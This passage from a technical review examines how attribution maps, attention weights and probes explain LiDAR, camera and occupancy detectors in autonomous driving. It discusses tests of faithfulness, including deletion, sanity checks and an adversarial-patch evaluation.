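FFAM leads in every column, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the test. On Waymo, OccAM comes second in insertion but last in deletion, behind Grad-CAM, whose top point fell inside the right box only 3% of the time. Liu and colleagues think random removal works poorly with the larger number of points in Waymo's scans.

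The FFAM paper also reports the share of the total attribution that lies inside the labelled box, which is 66% for FFAM and 2% for OccAM on KITTI. It explains OccAM's low figure as the result of noise from the random deletions. OccAM's formula could also explain it, because a point that makes no difference to the detection gets the average similarity as its score, not zero. A scan contains far more background points than object points, so most of the total lies outside the box unless that average is subtracted first.

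Factorisation contributed little to the deletion result. Deletion was 0.082 with the gradients alone, fell to 0.076 with the new way of spreading scores over the points, and fell to 0.071 with factorisation. Over the same steps, the pointing score rose from 0.933 to 0.991, while insertion dropped very slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detector relies partly on an object's surroundings, which the more compact maps leave out. Their choice of 64 concepts had a similar effect. It put more of the map on the object than eight concepts did, but scored slightly worse on deletion and insertion.

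### What the maps found on cars and pedestrians

FFAM's maps for the SECOND detector on the KITTI dataset, averaged over many objects, highlight the four corners of a car. Only the height of the predicted box depends mainly on the top of the car. OccAM's maps for the same detector design and dataset instead highlight the roof and front window pillars, while the doors contribute little. For pedestrians, both methods highlight the head and shoulders.

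The two research groups may have used separately trained copies of SECOND, which could have learned different cues. The methods also differ, since OccAM measures what happens when most of the scan is missing and FFAM measures how the output responds to small changes in a complete scan. If the network can use either a corner or the roof for a detection, each method might highlight a different one. Running both methods on one trained network and then deleting the corners or the roof would help to test these explanations.

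FFAM's average maps for false detections look much like those for correct ones, although the false boxes had only about a third of the point density. Liu and colleagues conclude that the detector reports a false object because it has found a pattern similar to that of a real object. This similarity makes the maps alone a poor warning of false detections. It fits only loosely with the strong result of the plain class score in the XC experiments, since an average can hide differences between individual boxes.

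### Why points inside the box prove little

The pointing game compares a map with human labels, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it measures plausibility. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) warns that a map can align closely with the object even when the model used the context.

For the PointPillars boxes that contain no laser points, every possible map counts as a miss, even a perfectly faithful one that marks the gap in the ground. The score also depends on how people drew the boxes. OccAM's pointing score for PointPillars rose from 0.90 to 0.97 when Schinagl and colleagues enlarged the labelled boxes by 10%, although the detector and the maps stayed the same. KITTI's boxes leave out the side mirrors of cars, and a map's highest-scoring point often fell there.

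### Scans that no sensor would record

Deletion and insertion need no human labels, but they give the detector unfamiliar inputs. If the person at the kerb walked away, the laser beams would hit the wall behind, whereas deleting the person's points leaves a hole. Schinagl and colleagues argue that groups of missing points are common in real scans because objects hide one another. But in those scans, the nearer object returns points of its own.

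Deleting points from a LiDAR scan can leave a gap, which can itself suggest an object to PointPillars. When the model's confidence changes after a deletion, the gap may account for part of the change.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) studied the same problem in images, where researchers replace the deleted pixels with grey, blur or some other filling. The fillings that removed the most information also made the images least like the model's training data, and none of the fillings in use avoided this trade-off. Insertion is biased too, because it starts from an empty input unlike the training data and so favours maps whose first few steps make the input resemble that data again.

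One remedy is to train the model on the altered data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) removes the inputs that a map ranks highest from every training and test example, then retrains the network. If accuracy drops, the removed inputs were probably informative. If it doesn't, they may have been useless, or the remaining inputs may contain the same information. The retrained network may also have learned to use cues that the original did not.

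*MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) leaves the network unchanged and makes the altered inputs more realistic. It is designed for networks that classify single objects, and it replaces the masked parts of a point cloud with patches from a collection of realistic shapes. In a street scene, a similar method would have to fill in the wall behind a person whose points are masked.

### Randomising the weights

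Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replace a network's trained weights with random numbers, either in one layer at a time or in progressively more layers, and compute the saliency map again. If the map looks the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. In their smallest example, the network is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map and the gradient passes the check. Some of the image saliency methods they tested on real networks failed it.

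The weight-randomisation check matters for LiDAR because a map can only colour existing points. Even a map from an untrained network would show the outline of a car or a person, which a viewer could easily mistake for evidence of understanding. The papers on Sparse Activation Maps, OccAM, XC and FFAM don't report the check. *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (Wang, 2026) did use it on networks that recognise human actions in point-cloud video, and the maps lost their correlation with the originals once the weights were random.

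Passing a sanity check is a minimum requirement, and whether a method passes depends on the setting. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which covers 2D detectors, the result depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the task also matters. It used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation both passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

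### One map for a whole class

The newest of these methods, Saliency-LiDAR (SALL), pools the attributions of many objects into one top-down map for each class instead of explaining single boxes. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) describes the method, and an earlier version appeared in *Adversarial 3D Virtual Patches using Integrated Gradients* (2024).

SALL applies Integrated Gradients to the positions of the points. At the start, all the points of an object sit at one corner of the region around it. In 25 steps they move outwards to their real positions:

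p′ = b + (n/25) · (p − b)

Here b is the corner, p is the real position of a point on the ground plane, and n is the step number. Halfway through the steps, a 4 m car is only about 2 m long. Many of the gradients are therefore computed on miniature cars, which were absent from the detector's training data. SALL then rotates every object to the same heading, divides its region into 64 × 32 cells and sums the attributions in each cell over all scenes.

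You et al. made attribution maps for PointPillars and SECOND using data from KITTI and nuScenes. For cars 5 to 8 m ahead, most of the positive attribution lies along the edges, while values at the centre are weaker and sometimes negative. Attribution is concentrated at the left corner in the PointPillars map and in an L shape along two sides of the car in the SECOND map.

The L shape may partly reflect the number of points in each cell rather than their importance. A laser scanner usually captures only two sides of a car, and their points form an L. SALL adds up attributions, so a cell that often contains many points can reach a high total even if each point matters little. Comparison with a map of point counts would help to separate the effect of the number of points from the importance of each one.

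You and colleagues tested the maps with an attack, in which disturbing the marked regions made cars disappear from the output sooner than disturbing random ones. The maps therefore contain some information about what the detectors need. The next table shows how well a map from one detector worked on the other, as the share of KITTI cars that went undetected:

| Source of the map | Missed by SECOND | Missed by PointPillars |
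|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 88.1% | 97.6% |
| PointPillars | 94.8% | 98.9% |
| Both combined | 95.3% | 99.4% |

The maps also transferred between datasets. PointPillars missed 96.6% of the nuScenes cars with the map from KITTI and 96.0% with the map from nuScenes. It missed 83.8% of the KITTI cars with the nuScenes map and 88.4% with the KITTI map.

You et al. reasonably take this as a sign that the maps capture weaknesses common to both detectors, but the table is also evidence against the maps as explanations of a particular network. The map from PointPillars worked better on SECOND than SECOND's own map did, although a faithful map of SECOND should work best on it. Most of the figures are also above 90%, so the test does little to distinguish a good map from a rough one. An engineer could learn from these maps that the edges of cars tend to matter, but not why PointPillars reported a particular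 car.

### Two detectors with the same attributions

Even a map free of all these problems can leave out how the pieces of evidence work together. Suppose the scan of the person at the kerb contains two cues, the legs and the upper body. One detector reports a pedestrian if it finds either cue, and another only if it finds both. With a = 1 if the legs are present, b = 1 if the upper body is, and 0 otherwise, their outputs are

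either cue: f = a + b − ab

both cues: f = ab

Suppose we remove cues at random, keeping each one half the time. The first detector always reports the person when the legs are present. When they are missing, it still reports the person half the time, because the upper body is present half the time. The legs therefore add 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The second detector reports the person half the time when the legs are present and never when they are missing, so the legs add 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The upper body also adds 0.5 for both detectors.

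Integrated Gradients gives the same result. Along the straight line from no cues to both, a = b = t. The gradient for the legs is 1 − t in the first detector and t in the second, and both integrate to 0.5. Shapley values, which average a cue's contribution over every order of adding the cues, are also 0.5 each.

OccAM's formula averages only over the runs in which a point was present, so its raw scores differ between the two detectors. The legs get 1.0 in the first detector and 0.5 in the second. But a background point that has no effect on the detection gets 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so the legs score 0.25 higher than the background in both maps. After rescaling to the same range of colours, the maps would be identical. On a real scan, the raw scores are hard to interpret because they also depend on how easy the object is to detect.

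The detectors fail in different scenes. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the second detector misses the pedestrian but the first doesn't. If two thin posts return points that look like a pair of legs, only the first falsely reports a pedestrian. An engineer couldn't predict either failure from the attributions alone.

Other measurements do tell them apart:

| Measurement | Either cue is enough | Both cues are necessary |
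|---|---|---|
| Attribution of each cue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop when one cue alone is missing | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |
| Smallest set that keeps the box | one cue | two cues |

The drop of 0 for the first detector is the same problem as with missing sensors, because the detector still predicts the box when the other cue is enough. Wang notes that removing one region at a time misleads in this way whenever the important structure spans several regions.

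The interaction compares all four combinations of the cues:

interaction = f(both) − f(legs only) − f(upper body only) + f(neither)

For the first detector this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for the second it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A negative value means that the cues can replace each other, and a positive one means that they work only together. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the general point that the values of single features can't reveal such relations and that a method has to report interactions separately. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of regions, since a scene with 30 regions has 435 pairs and more than a billion possible combinations.

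The last row of the table corresponds to what MiSS computes. It searches for the smallest set of regions that keeps the classifier's answer the same in a chosen share of trials when realistic patches replace everything else. Xing and Lagniez tested it on models of single objects, such as those in ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn shapes. The method returns only one such set, so for the detector that needs only one of the two cues, it would return either the legs or the upper body without showing that the other would also be enough.

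Wang's method measures the interaction between the shape of a body part and its motion. Wang tested it on two tasks built from real recordings, where the right answer was known in advance. In one, the classes differed only in how an arm moved, and in the other only in the arm's shape. A faithful explanation should give motion a larger role in the first task, and Wang's method did so for all three networks. For PSTNet, motion made up 86% of the arm's importance in the first task and 30% in the second. For P4Transformer, the gap was smaller, at 83% and 60%.

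These networks recognise actions such as waving from recordings of one person at a time. The nearest equivalent for a driving detector is the PointPillars model that Schinagl and colleagues trained without reflectivity. They knew that the network could not be using reflectivity, but not which of the remaining cues it used.

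## Tracing camera-based boxes and occupancy back to pixels

The attribution methods for LiDAR either run the detector many times or compute gradients through it. Explaining a camera detector with object queries can take less computation, because the network already computes an attention weight for each image patch when a query gathers information from image features. Researchers can record these weights and draw them over the images. For the person at the kerb, this gives a heat map for every camera as soon as the detector outputs the box.

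### Attention maps for one box

Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, made the first such maps for a 3D detector with several cameras. Their detector, SpatialDETR, follows the design of DETR3D, but each query can read every patch in all six pictures instead of a few sampled points. In its basic form, the weight of patch i is

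αᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q comes from the query, kᵢ comes from the patch, and d is a fixed number that keeps the values in a moderate range. Each query's weights add up to 1 over all the patches.

SpatialDETR repeats this in six layers with several attention heads each, so every patch has many weights for the same query. To get one map, Beemelmanns and colleagues took the query that became the box, combined its weights, arranged them as six small grids and enlarged each grid to the size of its picture. They compared five ways of combining the weights:

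- Last layer: average the heads of the final layer and ignore the other layers.
- Mean: average over all heads and layers.
- Max: keep the largest weight that any head in any layer gave the patch.
- Grad-CAM: multiply each weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, remove negative results, then average.
- Gradient Rollout: use the same products, but also follow the information that queries exchange with one another.

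The choice between the mean and the max matters because the layers put weight on different parts of the image. If a patch on the person's shoe has a weight of 0.06 in one layer and 0 in the other five, it gets 0.01 on the mean map and 0.06 on the max map. For pedestrians, the weights were highest on the lower torso and legs, and a different part stood out in each layer. The LiDAR maps in the previous section highlighted the head and shoulders instead. A camera detector may need the feet because they show where the person touches the road, the cue that MonoDepth used to estimate distance. The maps can't confirm this because they don't show what the network did with the features from the legs.

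To test the maps, Beemelmanns and colleagues masked parts of the nuScenes validation images with each image's mean colour and measured NDS. They masked the highest-scoring pixels first in one test and the lowest-scoring first in the other. All five methods did better than random maps. Max and Grad-CAM did best, followed by the mean, then the last layer and Gradient Rollout.

The maps also passed a weight-randomisation check, becoming meaningless when the whole network had random weights. When only the part with the queries had random weights and the image backbone kept its trained ones, the maps were noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects. A highlight on a pedestrian can therefore come partly from the backbone, even if no trained query selected it.

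The masking test is weaker evidence about individual boxes than it seems, because it adds up the maps of all the detected objects in a picture before masking, and NDS averages over the whole dataset. A map that coloured in every car and pedestrian would probably do well too, even if it didn't show which pixels each box depended on. A comparison with masks made from the detector's own boxes would show how much the attention weights add. The method also ignores queries below the detection threshold, so an engineer can't use it to find out why the detector missed someone.

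### Shares for cameras and other sensors

A query's weights add up to 1 across all the cameras' images, so the sum of its weights on one image is that camera's share. Beemelmanns and colleagues used these shares to approximate how much each camera contributed when an object stood where two views overlap. For the person's query, the shares could be 55% for the front camera, 35% for the front-right camera and 10% for the other four combined.

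A follow-up from the same group, Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, extended the method to CMT, a detector that combines cameras with LiDAR. Its queries read 32,400 LiDAR tokens and 4,000 tokens from each of six cameras, 56,400 in all. The share of sensor m is

Cₘ = (attention on the tokens of sensor m) / (attention on all tokens)

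added up over the chosen queries. The weights again come from six layers, with eight heads each. The table gives the area under the curve of NDS as more of the input disappears, with NDS multiplied by 100:

| Map | Highest scores masked first (lower is better) | Lowest scores masked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.19 | 52.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.34 | 60.45 |
| Max | 12.89 | 65.52 |
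| Mean | 12.22 | 65.65 |
| Last layer | 11.21 | 64.61 |

The attention maps clearly locate input that the detector needs, but the ranking of the methods has changed since 2023. Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods on SpatialDETR but is the weakest of the four on CMT. The last layer was one of the weaker methods on SpatialDETR but is the best on one of the two CMT tests. The best way of combining weights for one detector may therefore not be the best for another.

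These results support the maps within each sensor, but not the sensors' shares. The test masks the same percentage of every camera picture and of the LiDAR grid, so it doesn't show whether a sensor with a 70% share matters more than one with 10%. The shares also need a baseline. If a query spread its attention evenly over all tokens, LiDAR would get 32,400 / 56,400, or 57%, and each camera 7%, because LiDAR has more tokens. A 60% share for LiDAR would therefore be close to the result of even attention.

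A large share also does not mean that the box would disappear without the sensor. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained CMT with whole sensors switched off at random so that it could work with either the cameras or the LiDAR. Their test car displays attention maps in real time, and its detector takes about 24 milliseconds per scan. That version uses only LiDAR, so they have not yet run the camera maps or the shares in the car.

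Adding one sensor can also change what a model uses from another. *Lift-Attend-Splat* (2023) describes a fusion model that used camera features from all over an object when trained with cameras alone, but mainly from the upper part when trained with LiDAR as well. Its designers suggest that the model selects the camera features that best complement the LiDAR data. This is plausible, but it rests on attention maps from one layer. Such differences also make a camera share hard to interpret, since 30% may refer to different evidence in different models.

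Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, divided up the output itself instead of the attention. They worked with versions of SimpleBEV, which marks vehicles on a top-down grid. Their method runs the network once on all the sensor data and records how every nonlinear step behaved. It then fixes those steps, which makes the network linear, and passes each sensor's data through separately. The output becomes an exact sum:

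output = camera part + radar part + remainder

In one scene, the radar part contained a vehicle that hardly appeared in the camera part. This is more informative than an attention share, because the parts add up to the real output. But they don't predict what the network would do without a sensor. Consider a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

| Camera input | Radar input | Unit's output | Camera part | Radar part | Output without radar |
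|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the second row, the camera gets no credit, although the unit would respond strongly to the camera alone.

Park and colleagues tested the separation by replacing one sensor's data with data from an unrelated scene. When they replaced the radar data, the new radar part had a correlation of 0.05 with the old one, while the camera part stayed the same (1.00). The method guarantees the camera result, because the nonlinear steps stay fixed at their original settings and the new radar data never enter the calculation of the camera part. The remainder uses no sensor data directly, yet it still showed some vehicles, probably because the fixed steps contain information about the scene. In fusion models with attention, some terms multiply camera features by radar features, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that these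 terms belong to neither sensor alone.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights are useful for showing which image features a query attended to, but they don't fully explain a detection. One reason is that these features already mix information from different parts of the input. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that the input to an attention layer need not be the input to the model. The problem is smaller in SpatialDETR than in *Foundation4D* because SpatialDETR processes each image separately before the queries attend to its features, so each feature mixes information only from within one image.

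The other reason is that a weight leaves out the value it multiplies. Suppose a query reads two patches, and v measures how strongly each patch's features push towards "pedestrian":

| Patch | Weight α | Value v | Contribution α · v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Post | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The attention map would highlight the coat, although the post contributed more. Grad-CAM can correct this in simple cases. The gradient of Σ αᵢvᵢ with respect to αᵢ is vᵢ, so multiplying it by the weight αᵢ gives the true contribution. In a real detector, several layers follow, so the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM did worse than plain attention on CMT.

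The dispute began with language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They mainly tested networks in which a recurrent layer mixes information between words before the attention layer.

Neither condition held reliably. For one negative film review, the network put its largest attention weight on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace moved the attention to "was" and got practically the same output. Attention also agreed only weakly with gradients in most tasks. On negative IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order of importance.

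Replacing the recurrent layer with one that processes every word separately raised the correlation on those reviews to 0.65. On a question-answering task that required combining two facts, the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.84. The simpler network differs in other ways too, but the result suggests that attention is a better guide to the input when nothing has mixed the features beforehand. If so, attention maps should be more trustworthy for SpatialDETR than for *Foundation4D*.

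Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had instead changed the attention weights directly, separately for each text, which doesn't show that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could provide one valid explanation among several, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

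They proposed four tests:

1. Replace the learned weights with equal ones. If accuracy stays the same, as it nearly did on two news datasets, the task is unsuitable for the debate because the network didn't need attention.
2. Train the network again with other random seeds, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
3. Give the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context, and check whether they help it.
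4. Train a complete second network to make the same predictions with different attention.

The fourth test produced networks that were about as accurate as the originals but had clearly different weights. However, those weights were usually much less useful to the simpler network in the third test, as these F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) show:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Film reviews | Diabetes records |
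|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.700 | 0.503 |

On a third dataset, records of patients with anaemia, the altered weights worked as well as the original ones. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task, but this does not show how the network reached a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation.

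The defenders' case is in one respect stronger for 3D detectors than for text. If every SpatialDETR query gave equal weight to all patches, all the queries would receive the same average of the six images, and none could locate its own object. The network needs its attention for this, so it would almost certainly pass the first test. The masking results also show that patches with high weights matter, at least together.

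But the critics' main points also apply. Features mix before a query attends to them, value vectors can matter more than attention weights, and several different sets of evidence may each be enough for a detector to produce the same box. The studies of SpatialDETR and CMT don't repeat the second, third and fourth tests. Retraining SpatialDETR with several seeds would show whether its focus on the legs is a stable property of the design or an accident of one training run. The attention map for the person at the kerb is best treated as a list of places to test, by masking the post or the legs and running the detector again.

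*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to measure the importance of inputs when other methods exist for that purpose. For detectors, the reason is speed. Beemelmanns and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights need not reflect causal influence, but methods that mask the input thousands of times are too slow for a moving car. They left one such method out of their comparison because it took too long. Speed matters much less to an engineer who reviews a single detection after the drive.

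Gradients can also trace an output back to the pixels. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a driving model that turns seven camera views into a planned path, and compares two image encoders on scenes such as a left turn at night. The encoders' attribution maps mark broadly similar objects, but one map is more concentrated, with less attribution on sky and buildings. *TuringPAI* describes this difference as qualitative. A more concentrated map is more plausible, but it isn't necessarily more faithful to how the model produced its output.

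Plausible attention maps may not help people either. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) asked whether the maps improved people's trust in the model and their reliance on it. They studied only tasks in which attention weights agreed well with other measures of importance, and concluded that attention was unsuitable as an explanation even in those tasks.

### What would count as a reason for one voxel

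An occupancy network gives every voxel a score for each class, so the simplest explanation would be an attribution map for one of these scores. For a voxel at a person's head, the map would mark the pixels that raise or lower the "pedestrian" score. One map per voxel in the Occ3D grid would mean 640,000 maps, many of them nearly identical because neighbouring voxels share most of their features. An engineer would probably prefer one map for the dozen or so voxels that form the person.

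Medical imaging has an easier version of this problem. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) deals with networks that label the voxels of a 3D scan. The input and output share the same voxels, so the measurement at a voxel is an obvious candidate for the evidence behind its label. A camera-based occupancy network has no input voxels, so its evidence has to come from 2D images through a depth estimate or a learned sampling step.

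What the relevant pixels show also depends on whether the voxel is occupied or free. For a voxel on the front of the person's coat, the natural evidence is the patch of coat in the same line of sight. The same patch is the natural evidence for a free voxel halfway along that line, because the camera can see the coat only if the space in front of it is empty.

No pixel shows a voxel on the far side of a parked car. Suppose two streets look identical in every picture, but a child is crouching behind the car in one of them. The network receives the same input x in both cases, so it must produce the same output f(x). Its prediction for the hidden voxel can depend only on what the pictures show, such as the near side of the car, and on what usually lay behind such cars in the training data.

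Training on all the Occ3D labels rewards a network for filling in the far side of a parked car from the near side, because the labels include laser points collected after the recording car had passed it. Networks trained only on observed voxels get no labels for the hidden ones, which leads to the thick surfaces that Liu and colleagues found.

The 2024 review *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* describes two networks with dedicated components for spreading information between voxels. MonoScene learns how the classes of voxels in a scene relate to one another. SGN first finds "seed" voxels for which it has good evidence, then passes their classes on to the rest of the scene. Explaining SGN's prediction for a hidden voxel therefore takes at least two steps, from the pixels to the seeds and from the seeds to the hidden voxel.

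An attribution map would combine these steps into one picture. For the far side of the car, it would probably highlight the visible near side, and it might look the same as the map for the near side. The learned regularity, for example that cars are about 1.8 m wide, is stored in the network's weights, so the map wouldn't show it. To find it, an engineer could replace the car in the camera images with a wider van and check whether the filled voxels extend further back.

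Very little published work addresses such questions. There seems to be no occupancy counterpart to OccAM's Laser or the SpatialDETR maps that explains individual voxels and then tests the explanations by masking. Beemelmanns and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2026 about 3D perception in general, noting that most explanation methods deal with 2D images. Some recent occupancy research looks at reliability instead. *VoxSAOR* (2026), for example, uses the consistency of the classes around each voxel to estimate how stable a prediction is. That can help an engineer decide how far to trust a voxel, but it doesn't identify the evidence behind the prediction. The gap also affects developers who use occupancy maps to explain a planner's choices, because the maps themselves remain unexplained.

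### Linking image regions to 3D classes

The closest attempt is *Semantic Causality-Aware Vision-Based 3D Occupancy Prediction* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a fault in lift-style occupancy networks called semantic ambiguity. If the depth estimate or the camera calibration is slightly wrong, features from a car in the picture can land on a tree in the 3D grid. Because the label there is "tree", training teaches the network to associate car features with trees. The network may still reach the right answer for a poor reason.

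Their remedy starts from a principle, that a 3D prediction of a class should depend mainly on image regions of the same class. To measure this, they take all the voxels whose true label is class s, add up the image features that landed there, and compute the gradient of this sum with respect to each place in the image features. In a basic lift-style network, the result is easy to write down:

A_s(u, v) = sum of the depth weights p_d(u, v) over all distances d at which the voxel has class s

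A_s is therefore the share of a pixel's features that lands in voxels of class s. In the example from the first section, a pixel on the person had 70% of its weight at 18 m and 30% at 25 m. If there is a wall at 25 m, A_s is 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for the wall's class.

The training loss compares A with labels for the picture. Let Y be 1 if the pixel shows class s and 0 otherwise:

loss = −[Y · log A + (1 − Y) · log(1 − A)]

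For the pixel on the person, the "pedestrian" loss is −log 0.7, and the loss for the wall's class is −log(1 − 0.3), both about 0.36. Moving all the weight to 18 m would reduce both losses to zero. Training averages the loss over the pixels and uses one randomly chosen class per step to save time.

Chen and colleagues also changed the lifting step. Their version can send different groups of features to different distances, learns small corrections to the camera parameters, and spreads features to neighbouring voxels in a controlled way. They added the whole package to two existing networks and tested both on Occ3D, with correct camera parameters and with random errors in them. The scores are mIoU:

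| Network | Correct camera parameters | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDetOcc | 37.1 | 25.1 |
| BEVDetOcc with the new method | 38.3 | 35.5 |
| ALOcc | 40.1 | 31.3 |
| ALOcc with the new method | 40.9 | 39.6 |

Under normal conditions, BEVDet gains a modest 1.2 points. This is 3.2% of its original score, though the paper's introduction calls it a 3.2% absolute improvement. The new loss accounts for only part of the gain. BEVDetOcc scored 37.5 with the loss alone in place of the usual depth training, and the changes to the lifting step added the rest. The gain under camera errors is much larger, and much of it may come from the learned camera corrections.

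Another experiment compared two kinds of ideal geometry. BEVDetOcc scored 44.5 with true LiDAR depths and 50.5 when each pixel's features went to every voxel along its line of sight that had the pixel's class. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their principle. But the second version uses the correct 3D labels to place features, including behind visible surfaces, which gives the model part of the answer and may account for some of the six-point gain.

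### Whether alignment makes a network easier to understand

Chen and colleagues present example maps of gradients traced from the final predictions back to the image features. With their method, the maps for "traffic cone", "pedestrian" and "car" concentrate more closely on the right objects. A reader might conclude that the network has become more interpretable as well as more accurate.

This has some merit. If features from the person's pixels reliably land in the person's voxels, an engineer who starts from a voxel has a better idea of where to look in the image. The loss acts on the path evidence takes through the network, which an ordinary accuracy score doesn't measure.

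However, the loss uses classes instead of individual objects, so it does not penalise features from one parked car that land on another car behind it. It also constrains only the lifted features. Later layers mix neighbouring voxels before the network assigns classes, and they can still use the post as evidence for the person.

In a basic lift-style network, A depends only on the depth weights and the labels, so it also can't show what the image features contain. Replacing every feature with random numbers wouldn't change A if the depth weights stayed the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that features at the edge of a car may contain information about a tree next to it. Likewise, a feature from the person's coat could go to the right voxel and still contain information about the post.

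The example maps can't settle these questions. Training pushed the network to match image regions to labels, so we would expect the maps to agree with the labels. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, judging an explanation by such maps also rewards plausibility. A network can have good reason to use evidence from another class, such as the road under a car, and a faithful map would show that.

The results so far are good evidence that alignment improves accuracy and greatly improves robustness to camera errors, but weak evidence that it makes the network easier to understand. To test that directly, researchers could mask the person's pixels in one run and the post's in another, using both the original and the aligned network, and count how many of the person's voxels disappear. If the aligned network uses cleaner evidence, masking the person should remove more of those voxels than it does in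 the original network, and masking the post should remove fewer.

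## Reading the internal features with probes and sparse autoencoders

Attribution and attention maps trace an output back to pixels or laser points, but they don't show which internal variable a detector used to tell the person at the kerb from the post. To find that variable, an engineer has to study the internal features, either by training a small model to read a chosen property from them or by splitting them into parts people can recognise. Researchers have tried both on driving networks, mostly in 2026.

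### What a linear probe can establish

A probe is a small model that predicts a property from a network's features while the network itself stays frozen. The simplest kind is linear. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether there is a pedestrian in a certain place, it computes

p = σ(w · f + b)

where f is the list of features, w holds one weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, using examples with known answers. If the probe then does well on new examples, the property is decodable from the features.

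A probe can decode a property that the network does not use. Suppose a detector stores two numbers for a cluster of laser points, its height h and its number of points n, and the next layer computes the pedestrian score as 0 · h + 1 · n. A probe with the weights (1, 0) reads the height perfectly, but doubling h leaves the score unchanged.

A probe can predict a property that the network never stored. For example, if tall clusters usually have many points, a probe can estimate height from n alone. A large probe can also compute much of the answer itself, since a big enough network could learn to find pedestrians in raw pixels. Researchers therefore prefer small probes, and careful studies include a control probe with less informative input.

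### Probes of a grid and of object queries

In *BEVLM*, Monninger, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a linear probe to the BEV grid of UniAD, a network that detects objects and plans a path. They mainly wanted to let language models work with such grids, and used the probe as a baseline. They tested it on 3,609 yes-or-no questions about nuScenes scenes, such as whether pedestrians are standing in front of the car.

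For each question, the probe takes the grid cells in the named direction, keeps the largest value of each feature across those cells, and applies a linear classifier for the relevant object class. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The third row uses the boxes from UniAD's own detection head, and the last row uses InternVL3, a language model with 8 billion parameters that receives the grid through a small trained adapter.

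| Source of the answer | Pedestrians | Traffic cones | Cars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the training data | 81.9 | 59.6 | 92.7 | 78.2 |
| Linear probe | 87.2 | 83.8 | 94.6 | 88.7 |
| UniAD's boxes | 90.9 | 99.0 | 91.1 | 92.8 |
| Language model | 94.8 | 94.0 | 97.7 | 95.3 |

The grid contains information about these objects that can be extracted with a weighted sum. The probe scores 24 points higher than always giving the most common answer for traffic cones, but only 5 points higher for pedestrians. It probably underestimates what the grid contains, because its classifier depends on the class and the direction but not on the status, so it must give the same answer for parked and moving cars in the same view.

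The language model did better than UniAD's boxes, which Monninger and colleagues had to convert into answers with fixed rules. For example, they counted an object as moving if its predicted speed exceeded 0.2 m/s. For cars, the converted boxes did worse than always giving the most common answer, so the conversion may cause many of the errors. Unlike the detection head, the adapter had also trained on questions of this kind. The language model's better results therefore don't necessarily mean that the grid holds information that the detection head fails to use.

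These results don't show what any particular box depends on. The probe may read "pedestrian" from features that the detection head ignores. To find out, someone would have to erase the probe's direction from the grid and rerun the detection head.

Kim, Samplawski and Marlin (2026) studied object queries instead of a grid in *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*. They found no earlier work that had probed the queries of such detectors. The five networks they studied, including the original DETR, detect objects in single images and output only classes and 2D boxes. None had been trained on 3D labels. The probes had to predict how far away each object was.

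The study includes a good control, a probe that receives only the four numbers of the predicted 2D box. The table shows DETR's average distance errors for cars in Virtual KITTI 2, a set of computer-generated driving scenes:

| Input to the probe | Linear probe | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 2D box only | 4.27 m | 1.02 m |
| Object query | 1.01 m | 0.54 m |

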